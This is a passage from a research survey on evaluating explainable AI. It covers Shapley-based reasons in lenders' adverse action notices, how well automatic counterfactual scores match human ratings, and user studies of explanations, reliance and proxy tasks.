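Their case study is the adverse action notice, in which US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing an application. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this requirement, says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, though the lender needn't say how or why each one counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still applies. It is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their applications or find errors.

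Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed grouping related features into factors and using Shapley values to divide among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation, and ask whether the choice of comparisons suits the notice's purpose.

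That choice includes the reference profile. If the small lender can state only one reason, the profile can decide which reason it gives.

| Reference profile | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 70, no missed payments | −2.5 | −2.0 | Income |
| Income 50, one missed payment | −0.5 | −1.0 | Missed payments |
| Income 60, two missed payments | −1.5 | 0 | Income |

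Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved them, and show where the application fell short. One of the regulation's examples uses average scores among applicants at or just above the threshold. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a profile, but their illustration uses a stronger applicant who is at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. In the small lender's case, this argument rules out the first profile but gives no reason to prefer either of the other two, which both lie exactly on the threshold.

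The other problem is how to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this |
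|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the risk score most. Ranking factors by the last column wouldn't always solve this problem. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking wouldn't attribute the penalty to either factor.

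Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why dividing up joint effects should matter more than pointing applicants to the most useful correction. They don't propose a replacement rule, and they leave the choices of assessment and aggregation in this procedure for future work, so the case study justifies part of one of the three choices.

### Open choices or unreliable measures?

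Others draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judged in 2025 that some of these measures are not reliable enough for real use, and Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs.

An open choice about what to measure explains the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness well, because someone might reasonably want to know either. It explains Tomsett and colleagues' results less well, because hardly anyone has a reason to care whether a deleted pixel becomes grey or a random colour, yet this changed which method ranked highest. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement may be part of the definition in some settings and a source of error in others. Comparing a loan applicant with a borderline case or with the average applicant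 answers two different questions that matter to a lender, while the replacement for a pixel is mostly a technical convenience.

The better scores of Song and colleagues' blurred maps are even harder to defend as reflecting another interpretation of faithfulness, because blurring added no information about the model. A lender could have good reasons for choosing a measure and still get a score that mainly reflects the shape of the deleted region or how unusual the altered inputs are.

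*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This helps to expose unreliable scores, but it also lets a lender choose the most favorable result. An auditor could guard against that by requiring the lender to choose and justify its measure before seeing any scores, then repeat the test with a different replacement value.

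## Do automatic scores for counterfactuals match human judgement?

One query shows whether a counterfactual is valid, but most inputs have many valid counterfactuals. Researchers use computed scores such as sparsity and proximity to choose among them and to compare search methods. Each score is a proxy for something people are assumed to want, such as a short explanation or advice that is easy to follow. Most of these scores have only weak support from experiments in which people rate counterfactuals or choose between them.

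### Seven scores

In the table, x′ is the counterfactual and d is a distance between two inputs. Lower is better for the first three scores, and higher is better for the rest.

| Score | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Keep the explanation simple |
| Proximity | Sum over features of (size of change ÷ scale of the feature) | Keep the change small |
| Closeness to data | Average d between x′ and the k known cases nearest to it | Keep x′ realistic |
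| Diversity | Average d between each pair of counterfactuals in a set | Offer a real choice |
| Oracle score | Share of counterfactuals that both the model and a second model assign to the wanted class | Catch changes that exploit a quirk of one model |
| Trust score | d from x′ to the nearest case of another class ÷ d from x′ to the nearest case of the wanted class | Check that x′ belongs with the wanted class |
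| Completeness | Number of the model's k most important features that change ÷ k | Cover what the model relied on |

Names and definitions vary between papers. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, call closeness to data "feasibility", although it doesn't measure whether anyone could make the change. *Navigating the Structured What-If Spaces* (2023) uses the table's definition of diversity, but some researchers calculate diversity within a single counterfactual. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes the oracle score and warns that it may reveal more about the second model than about the one being explained.

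Take two counterfactuals for the small lender's refused applicant, who has an income of 45 and two missed payments. One raises income to 60. The other raises it to 50 and removes one missed payment. Suppose 8 thousand of income counts as much as one missed payment, and the lender has records of four past applicants. It approved one with an income of 64 and two missed payments and one with an income of 58 and one missed payment. It refused one with an income of 52 and two missed payments and one with an income of 48 and one missed payment. With k = 1, the scores are:

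| Score | Income 60, two missed payments | Income 50, one missed payment | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 | Income 60 |
| Proximity | 1.88 | 1.63 | Income 50 |
| Closeness to data | 0.50 | 0.25 | Income 50 |
| Trust score | 2.00 | 0.25 | Income 60 |
| Completeness | 0 | 1 | Income 50 |

The second counterfactual is closer to the data because it closely resembles a past applicant, but its trust score is low because the lender refused that applicant. It scores higher on completeness because missed payments have the largest Shapley value. The other two scores, diversity and the oracle score, apply more naturally to sets of counterfactuals. This pair's diversity is 2.25, the distance between the two counterfactuals. Both lie exactly on the decision boundary, so a slightly stricter second model would refuse both, and their oracle score would be 0%.

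Even scores with the same purpose can disagree. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods for image counterfactuals using several measures of plausibility. On handwritten digits, the prototype method did best on a measure based on how well autoencoders reconstruct the image. It did worst on Moran's I, which is low when neighbouring pixels have dissimilar values, as in a checkerboard pattern.

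### Ratings of 85 counterfactuals

An experiment published in March 2026 compared all seven scores with human ratings. Its 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They answered five questions about each, including whether it was plausible, had enough detail and satisfied them. The researchers also combined the five answers into one measure of quality.

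Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with combined quality. The correlation was 0.307, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations also differed between datasets. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with satisfaction, detail and combined quality (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several of the ratings (0.37 to 0.52). In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

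The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, so this conclusion is right only if the ratings were reversed before the analysis, making higher numbers better. If they weren't, both preferences would be the opposite. The finding that most automatic scores are weakly related to quality holds either way, because reversing a scale changes only the sign of a correlation.

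The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, using five kinds of statistical model. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average rating gives an R² of about 0, and worse predictions give a negative R². Linear regression averaged −1.25. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.47. The researchers highlight satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, where the best random forest reached 0.33 using three scores. That figure overstates how well the scores predict satisfaction, because it is the best of 127 attempts on a small sample. Using more than three or four scores made the predictions worse.

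These results are better evidence against strong relationships than against modest ones. Each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, and in a sample of 30 a correlation has to exceed 0.36 to be significant. Predictions from up to seven scores are also likely to fail with so few examples. Some of the differences between datasets may be due to chance. The correlations had an average standard deviation of 0.31 across datasets, and samples of this size would produce a little under 0.2 even if the true correlations were identical.

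The counterfactuals also all came from one search method. If that method made them similar in sparsity, for example, the experiment could not show how people react to large differences in sparsity. The participants were members of the public, and nobody tested how much they knew about mushrooms or heart disease.

### Which advice would people follow?

Proximity is supposed to show how easy advice is to follow, so it matters whether people are more willing to act on nearer counterfactuals. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) reports an experiment with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants entered their own details, received a refusal, and rated five suggested sets of changes. The researchers built these sets by comparing each participant with people who earned a third more. One set had the fewest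 changes, one had the smallest total change, and the other three were random.

Participants' willingness to accept a suggestion did not correlate with its sparsity or proximity. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest distance but otherwise about the same. This may partly reflect how the experiment measured distance. The measure can't be expected to predict what people are willing to do, because it divided each feature's change by that feature's range. Starting to use the Facebook app therefore counted as much as rising from ordinary employee to company president.

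Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether the problem lies in using the same scale for everyone. In a pilot study, 20 online workers imagined being refused a loan and chose between two counterfactuals in each of 20 scenarios. They chose the one with better proximity about 64% of the time, and their choices matched sparsity about 69% of the time. Both scores therefore predicted choices better than guessing, which would be right half the time. In every pair, the counterfactual with worse proximity scored better on a distance weighted by the researchers' own estimates of how hard each feature is to change. Participants chose that one only 36% of the time, so adding the estimates made the distance a worse predictor of their choices.

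In the main study, 41 people made 25 such choices each, and the researchers used them to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. In a second session, participants chose the counterfactual nearest by their personal weights over the one nearest by ordinary proximity 80% of the time. Whether the numbers were round made no difference.

Participants also had limits. One said they couldn't raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose a model in which people first reject any counterfactual that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the nearest of the rest by their own weights. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, though these came from the same study the researchers used to develop it.

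A limit of 20% would rule out the only practical option for the small lender's applicant, which is to earn a third more. Choudhury and colleagues' results also concern imagined loans, and someone who says they would rather raise their income than borrow less may do neither with a real loan.

### Ratings that predict other ratings

People's satisfaction with a counterfactual is much easier to predict from their ratings of its other qualities. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) created CounterEval, a dataset of ratings for 30 counterfactuals. In one, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The researchers deliberately varied the counterfactuals, and some recommend impossible changes, such as a different age. Each of 206 people rated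 all 30 for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, which took 42 minutes on average. The researchers excluded ten people whose answers looked careless.

A follow-up, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), predicted satisfaction from the other seven ratings: feasibility, trust, completeness, consistency, fairness, complexity and understandability. Together these accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. With the other ratings unchanged, an extra point on either was associated with a 0.36-point increase in satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness was the next strongest, at 0.17.

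When the researchers removed feasibility and trust and refitted the model, the remaining five ratings accounted for 58% of the variation, 18 percentage points less than before. This drop understates how much feasibility and trust contribute, because the ratings overlap so much that the remaining five still capture part of what those two measured.

One reason for the overlap is that people seem to judge an explanation as a whole and then give it similar marks on every criterion. Another is that some people are generous and others strict. If one person gives every explanation 5 on every criterion and another gives 2, trust predicts satisfaction perfectly, yet the ratings contain no information about which explanations are better. Domnich and colleagues found groups of raters whose marks were generally high and others whose marks were generally low.

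The questions about satisfaction and trust are also nearly the same. Participants rated satisfaction by how far they agreed that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and trust by how far they believed the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. Someone who doubts the changes would work can hardly think the explanation shows how to reach the outcome.

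None of this validates a computed score. Software can count how many features a counterfactual changes, but it can't directly measure how feasible a person will find it. To use Domnich and colleagues' result, a developer would need a computed score that predicts the feasibility rating, and the experiment with 85 counterfactuals suggests that the usual scores don't predict people's ratings well. Despite the shared name, the trust score in that experiment is a ratio of distances, while the trust rating measures a person's belief about whether advice will work.

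### Language models in place of raters

A language model could fill this gap by predicting how people would rate a counterfactual. Domnich and colleagues tested this on CounterEval by averaging the participants' ratings, sorting the averages into low, medium and high, and having models predict the category. Without training on the ratings, the best model, GPT-4, was right 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. After further training on most of the data, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 reached 85%.

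The 85% comes from a test in which the model had already been given other ratings of the same counterfactuals. Because the ratings are correlated, it could use a counterfactual's feasibility rating to predict its trust rating. On six new counterfactuals, the larger Llama model was right 81% of the time. It was always right about understandability, but that rating varied little because the researchers had worded every counterfactual clearly. Its accuracy was only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, the two ratings that matter most for satisfaction.

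The researchers also trained separate models to imitate four individual participants. Three of these models were correct about 90% of the time, and the fourth 66% of the time. Domnich and colleagues call this result tentative, but if it holds up, a lender might be able to predict which explanation suits a particular applicant instead of an average one.

They also warn that a model may reproduce biases in its training data, and that developers could optimize explanations for the model's ratings instead of people's. Thirty counterfactuals are too few to show how common either problem would be. Today's language models are much more capable than those in the experiment, so they might predict ratings better, but researchers would still need to compare their answers with those of real people.

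*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) asked 14 newer language models how willing someone would be to follow each of 200 plans for getting a loan. All 14 gave lower ratings to plans that required larger changes, with correlations between willingness and closeness ranging from 0.15 to 0.76. This agrees with an earlier finding that people are moderately less willing to act on more demanding plans. But the earlier study's materials were unavailable, so the researchers made new plans. The correlations compare the models' answers with distance, not with people's ratings of the same plans. In Tominaga and colleagues' experiment, distance made little difference to people beyond the very nearest suggestions. A language model that consistently rated nearer plans higher would then be repeating the assumption researchers wanted to test, that people prefer nearer plans.

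Language models can also help to set the distance itself. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) used them instead of people to judge how much effort changes require. The best results came from combining these judgements with the kind of statistical model that Choudhury and colleagues used to estimate personal weights. With this approach, a lender does not need to ask people to make many comparisons, but still has to ask each applicant about their own limits.

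### Letting the applicant choose

If no score reliably predicts what people want, a lender could leave more of the choice to applicants. Stępka and colleagues designed a method that pools counterfactuals from several search methods and removes any that are invalid or change features a person can't change. It then discards dominated counterfactuals, which are worse than another on some score and better on none.

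*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* gives an example in which nine search methods produced 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old man in a dataset about income. Five were invalid, and another 18 changed his race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, 46 were dominated, meaning that another counterfactual was at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing these left 13. The paper suggests showing people all the remaining counterfactuals if there are few enough. If there are too many, the software can choose the one nearest to a hypothetical ideal that has the best value on every score.

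This automatic choice depends on which scores the developer includes. For the small lender's applicant, an income of 60 is best on sparsity, while an income of 50 with one missed payment is best on proximity. If each score is rescaled so that the better option gets 0 and the worse gets 1, the two options are equally far from the ideal. Adding closeness to data as a third score makes the income of 50 the choice, while adding the trust score instead makes it the income of 60.

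On four datasets, Stępka and colleagues' method had a better average rank across seven measures than any of the individual search methods. However, the method chooses counterfactuals using three of those measures and enforces a fourth, and the evaluation involved no human participants. For the 24-year-old man, who worked 30 hours a week, the method chose a counterfactual that raised his capital gains from 0 to 17,327. This change counts as actionable because capital gains weren't listed as unchangeable, but few people in his position could make it.

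Discarding dominated counterfactuals can also remove one that somebody needs. If the software scores only proximity and sparsity, it discards the counterfactual with no missed payments, which is the one that would alert the applicant that their record includes someone else's missed payments.

### Popular but misleading explanations

A score that predicted ratings perfectly would still measure only which explanations people like. Suppose the small lender falsely told its applicant that an income of 55 would have been enough. An income of 55 is easier to reach than 60, so an applicant who can't run the model might well rate the false explanation as more feasible and just as trustworthy. Ratings are therefore useful only for comparing counterfactuals that someone has already checked against the model.

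Domnich and colleagues describe research by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that cited several causes, even when the added causes weren't factual. This casts doubt on the idea that people always want sparse explanations. It also means a developer could raise users' satisfaction by adding causes the model never used.

People's prior expectations also influence their ratings. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognized animals. Their choices correlated with the features they had said were important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. If the network had relied on the background instead, they probably wouldn't have chosen a faithful explanation.

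The form of an explanation also affects how satisfied people are with it. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who received causal explanations were less satisfied than people who received counterfactual ones, and even than people who received only a description. This is a reason to present explanations as counterfactuals if the aim is to satisfy people, but experiments have found that satisfaction and understanding of the model don't always rise together.

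Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that the trend towards feasible and actionable explanations has ethical downsides and can lead to what they call explanation hacking. A lender with many true counterfactuals to choose from could, for instance, report only those that make its decision look reasonable, and high ratings would encourage it to do so.

This could happen, for example, with CounterEval's fairness question, which is about whether the explanation is unbiased and avoids sensitive features. Every counterfactual that scored low on fairness also scored low on satisfaction. A counterfactual that reveals racial discrimination would presumably get low ratings on both, even though the unfairness is in the model and the explanation could help to prove it.

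## Do explanations help people in experiments?

People's ratings show whether they like an explanation. To find out whether it helps them, researchers have to give them a task and compare how well they do with different explanations, or with none. These experiments measure four main outcomes. Satisfaction is how people feel about an explanation. Understanding is what they learn about the model, which researchers usually judge by how well they predict its outputs. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Decision accuracy is how often people's final decisions are correct. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without changing another, or while making it worse.

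### How often do researchers test counterfactuals on people?

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users. Elsewhere they give the number as 25 out of 100, but both figures probably refer to the same 25 papers, which are 21% of the 117 papers in the review. Only seven of the 100 methods were tested in an experiment where people compared them with another method.

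The shortage of user tests is one of five deficits Keane and colleagues describe, and it makes the other four harder to fix. Developers call their counterfactuals plausible without evidence that people agree, and Keane and colleagues knew of no study showing which distance measure matches people's sense of how far apart two cases are. In experiments by Förster and colleagues, people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features to those that changed only one, although developers assume that changing fewer is better. Of the papers Keane and colleagues reviewed, 22% reported coverage, which is how reliably a method produces good counterfactuals over a range of cases. Only 40% compared their method with any alternative, including a variant of the same method.

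As a remedy, Keane and colleagues propose standard scores for proximity, sparsity and coverage, along with experiments to find out which versions of these scores matter to people. In the meantime, they would accept a rough definition of a good counterfactual, such as that it makes at most three changes, though this assumes part of what the experiments are supposed to establish.

There seems to be no newer count for counterfactual methods. Domnich and colleagues still cited the 21% figure in 2024, although they also listed several later user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 2026 figure of 11% covers explanation papers of all kinds, so it can't show whether testing of counterfactuals has become more common.

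### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others with one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

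In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

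The study compared five explanation methods: LIME, Anchor, prototype, decision boundary and a composite of the other four. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output, such as the presence of a certain word. The prototype method shows a typical example that the network treats as similar. The decision boundary method lists the edits that lead from the input to a nearby one with the other output, so it is a counterfactual explanation with the steps shown. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by dataset and then by test.

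| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on the income data and the prototype method's change in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even those two results are uncertain, because with 20 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance if no explanation helped. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the other methods may have had moderate effects that the study was too small to detect.

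In one case, neither explanation showed that an edit to a review would change the network's output. The network rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive but an edited version as negative. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the output positive. The edit removed that word, so the rule did not apply to the edited version. LIME gave very small weights to all the words that changed, which suggested that the output would stay the same. Only 7 of 13 predictions about the edited review were correct.

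Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The composite was among the highest-rated explanations, but it produced no clear improvement.

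*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied transparency instead of post-hoc explanation, in four experiments with 3,800 people. The model predicted New York apartment prices with a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Participants saw either the formula or only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even though they had enough information to calculate the answer.

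### Learning from counterfactuals

*Features of Explainability* describes an experiment in which 127 people learned to predict the outputs of an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. Participants guessed the output for 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another got a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." A third got only a description of the result. All three groups then judged 40 new cases with no feedback or explanation.

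| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over descriptions, or about two more correct answers in every 40. They were not clearly better than causal explanations for accuracy, but people were much more satisfied with them and trusted the app more than people given causal explanations. The differences in satisfaction between the description group and the other two groups could be due to chance. Judging by satisfaction alone would therefore have overestimated how much more people learn from counterfactuals than from causal explanations.

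Participants predicted better when the outcome depended on gender or on whether the person had eaten than when it depended on weight or drinking time. Features with fewer possible values seemed easier to learn. If so, the small lender's applicants might learn more from a counterfactual about missed payments than from one about income.

Counterfactuals did worse in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), which compared them with Shapley values, a transparent explanation of the algorithm and no explanation. They helped people see how to change the outcome but did not significantly improve their understanding, and may have made them worse at predicting other outcomes. One suggested reason is that counterfactuals focus people's attention on the features they can act on. Participants in the alcohol experiment saw 40 counterfactuals spread evenly over all five features,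 whereas a loan applicant who gets a single counterfactual about income learns nothing about how the lender treats missed payments.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used a game about feeding aliens to test which counterfactuals teach people the most. In each of 12 rounds, players chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed their pack, which then grew or shrank. After every second round, they saw counterfactuals showing what would have worked better. One group got the closest counterfactuals, and the other got ones the researchers called plausible, which had to come from the model's training data.

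The researchers expected players to learn more from plausible counterfactuals, but by the last two rounds the players with the closest counterfactuals had larger packs. Small changes to their own choices may have been easier to learn from. The two groups rated the feedback about equally helpful, at 3.70 out of 5 in one group and 3.64 in the other. Although the players with the closest counterfactuals made better choices, they were no better at naming the plants that mattered.

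This gives some support to minimal counterfactuals, even though closeness only modestly predicted which counterfactuals people chose in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study. But the game took place in an invented world, where players had no knowledge that would make one diet seem more plausible than another, whereas a loan applicant knows which combinations of income and debt are realistic. The researchers also excluded 26 of the 100 players for reasons such as inattention, 16 from the plausible group and 10 from the other, which could have affected the comparison.

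*ACTER* (2024) extends counterfactuals to software agents that learn by trial and error, showing how a different sequence of actions would have avoided a failure. Participants rated these explanations higher than non-actionable ones on every scale, including how useful and trustworthy they were, but were no better at identifying and correcting failures. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied how the type and presentation of counterfactuals affect lay people's understanding, and found an unmet need for justification of the explanations.

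### Decisions made with a model's advice

Many organizations use models to advise a person who makes the final decision. Ideally, the two together would be more accurate than either alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight earlier studies of explanations in such teams and found this improvement in none of them. (This is a different Bansal from Hase's co-author.) In one study, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as deceptive or genuine, the model 87%, and people helped by the model 75%.

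When a model is much more accurate than the people it advises, any explanation that persuades them to accept its answers will improve their accuracy, whether or not it is informative. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the model was, and some also saw an explanation from LIME or a human expert.

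For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw a LIME explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert wrote them. Yet participants liked the expert explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of those who received one version of them found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

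The average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Suppose the small lender's loan officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Officers see | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
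|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |

Decision accuracy is the same, but the officers who see explanations miss more of the model's mistakes. If the model's accuracy later fell to 60%, officers who behaved the same way would make 74 correct decisions out of 100 without explanations and 69 with them.

Explanations don't always make people rely too much on a model. In an experiment with book reviews, when the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the model's confidence. Most people working alone could spot these mistakes, and noticing obvious errors may have taught participants to be careful.

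Transparency can cause the same problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a formula that added $350,000 to an apartment's price for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. Understanding the model better also did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

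To measure reliance directly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people in a third experiment for an estimate before and after seeing the model's prediction, and calculated

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw only the eight-feature formula's predictions. But participants who saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because estimating prices first had made them notice the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments nearly removed the harm from showing the formula.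 The researchers suspect that people who see a formula have too much to take in and overlook unusual cases.

The evidence on over-reliance comes from few mistakes by the models. Bansal and colleagues' model was wrong on eight of 50 reviews in each set and seven of 20 logic questions, and the clearest result about transparency concerns a single invented apartment. Hundreds of people saw these cases, so there is little doubt about how they reacted to them, but it is less certain how people would react to other mistakes.

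### When a simplified task misleads

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task: it stands in for the decision the model is supposed to help with. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to that decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI system that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The system was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognized.

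In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them were given the system's recommendation and an explanation. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
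| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred one explanation in the proxy task and the other in the real task. The one they preferred in the real task left them worse at catching the system's mistakes. The proxy task didn't reveal this difference, because people predicted the system's output equally well with both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

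They think the difference is due to mental effort. People who have to predict a system's output must study the explanation, and they preferred the similar meals, which took less thought. But people making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. Eleven people who did the real task while thinking aloud behaved more like those doing the proxy task, and eight of the eleven preferred the similar meals. Talking through their reasoning probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

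This is a serious problem for human-grounded evaluation, which relies on simplified tasks. A proxy task measures what people can get from an explanation when they have to study it. A lender that picked the winner of such a test could give its loan officers an explanation that makes them worse at catching mistakes. Still, one comparison of two explanations about food does not show that proxy tasks always mislead. Predicting what the model will do is the real task for some people, such as an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats applicants with missed payments.

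Trust is also a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they got misleading explanations as when they got truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Doctors and patients in 2026

Application-grounded studies, in which real users do their real task, are still uncommon. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 comes closer than most. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia tested several forms of explanation for AI diagnosis of skin disease, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). Nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care doctors. A fluent explanation can convince someone of a wrong diagnosis, according to Columbia DBMI's *The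 Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The effect is much weaker in people with clinical training, but it doesn't disappear. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) concludes that adding explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

Researchers who tested such a tool only on volunteers would therefore overestimate how easily it misleads doctors, and those who tested it only on doctors would underestimate the danger to patients who use it at home.

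*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that compared doctors with people standing in for patients in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This fits the alcohol experiment, in which people also found counterfactuals satisfying. The result doesn't show whether patients who hear a counterfactual understand their diagnosis better or would notice if it were wrong.

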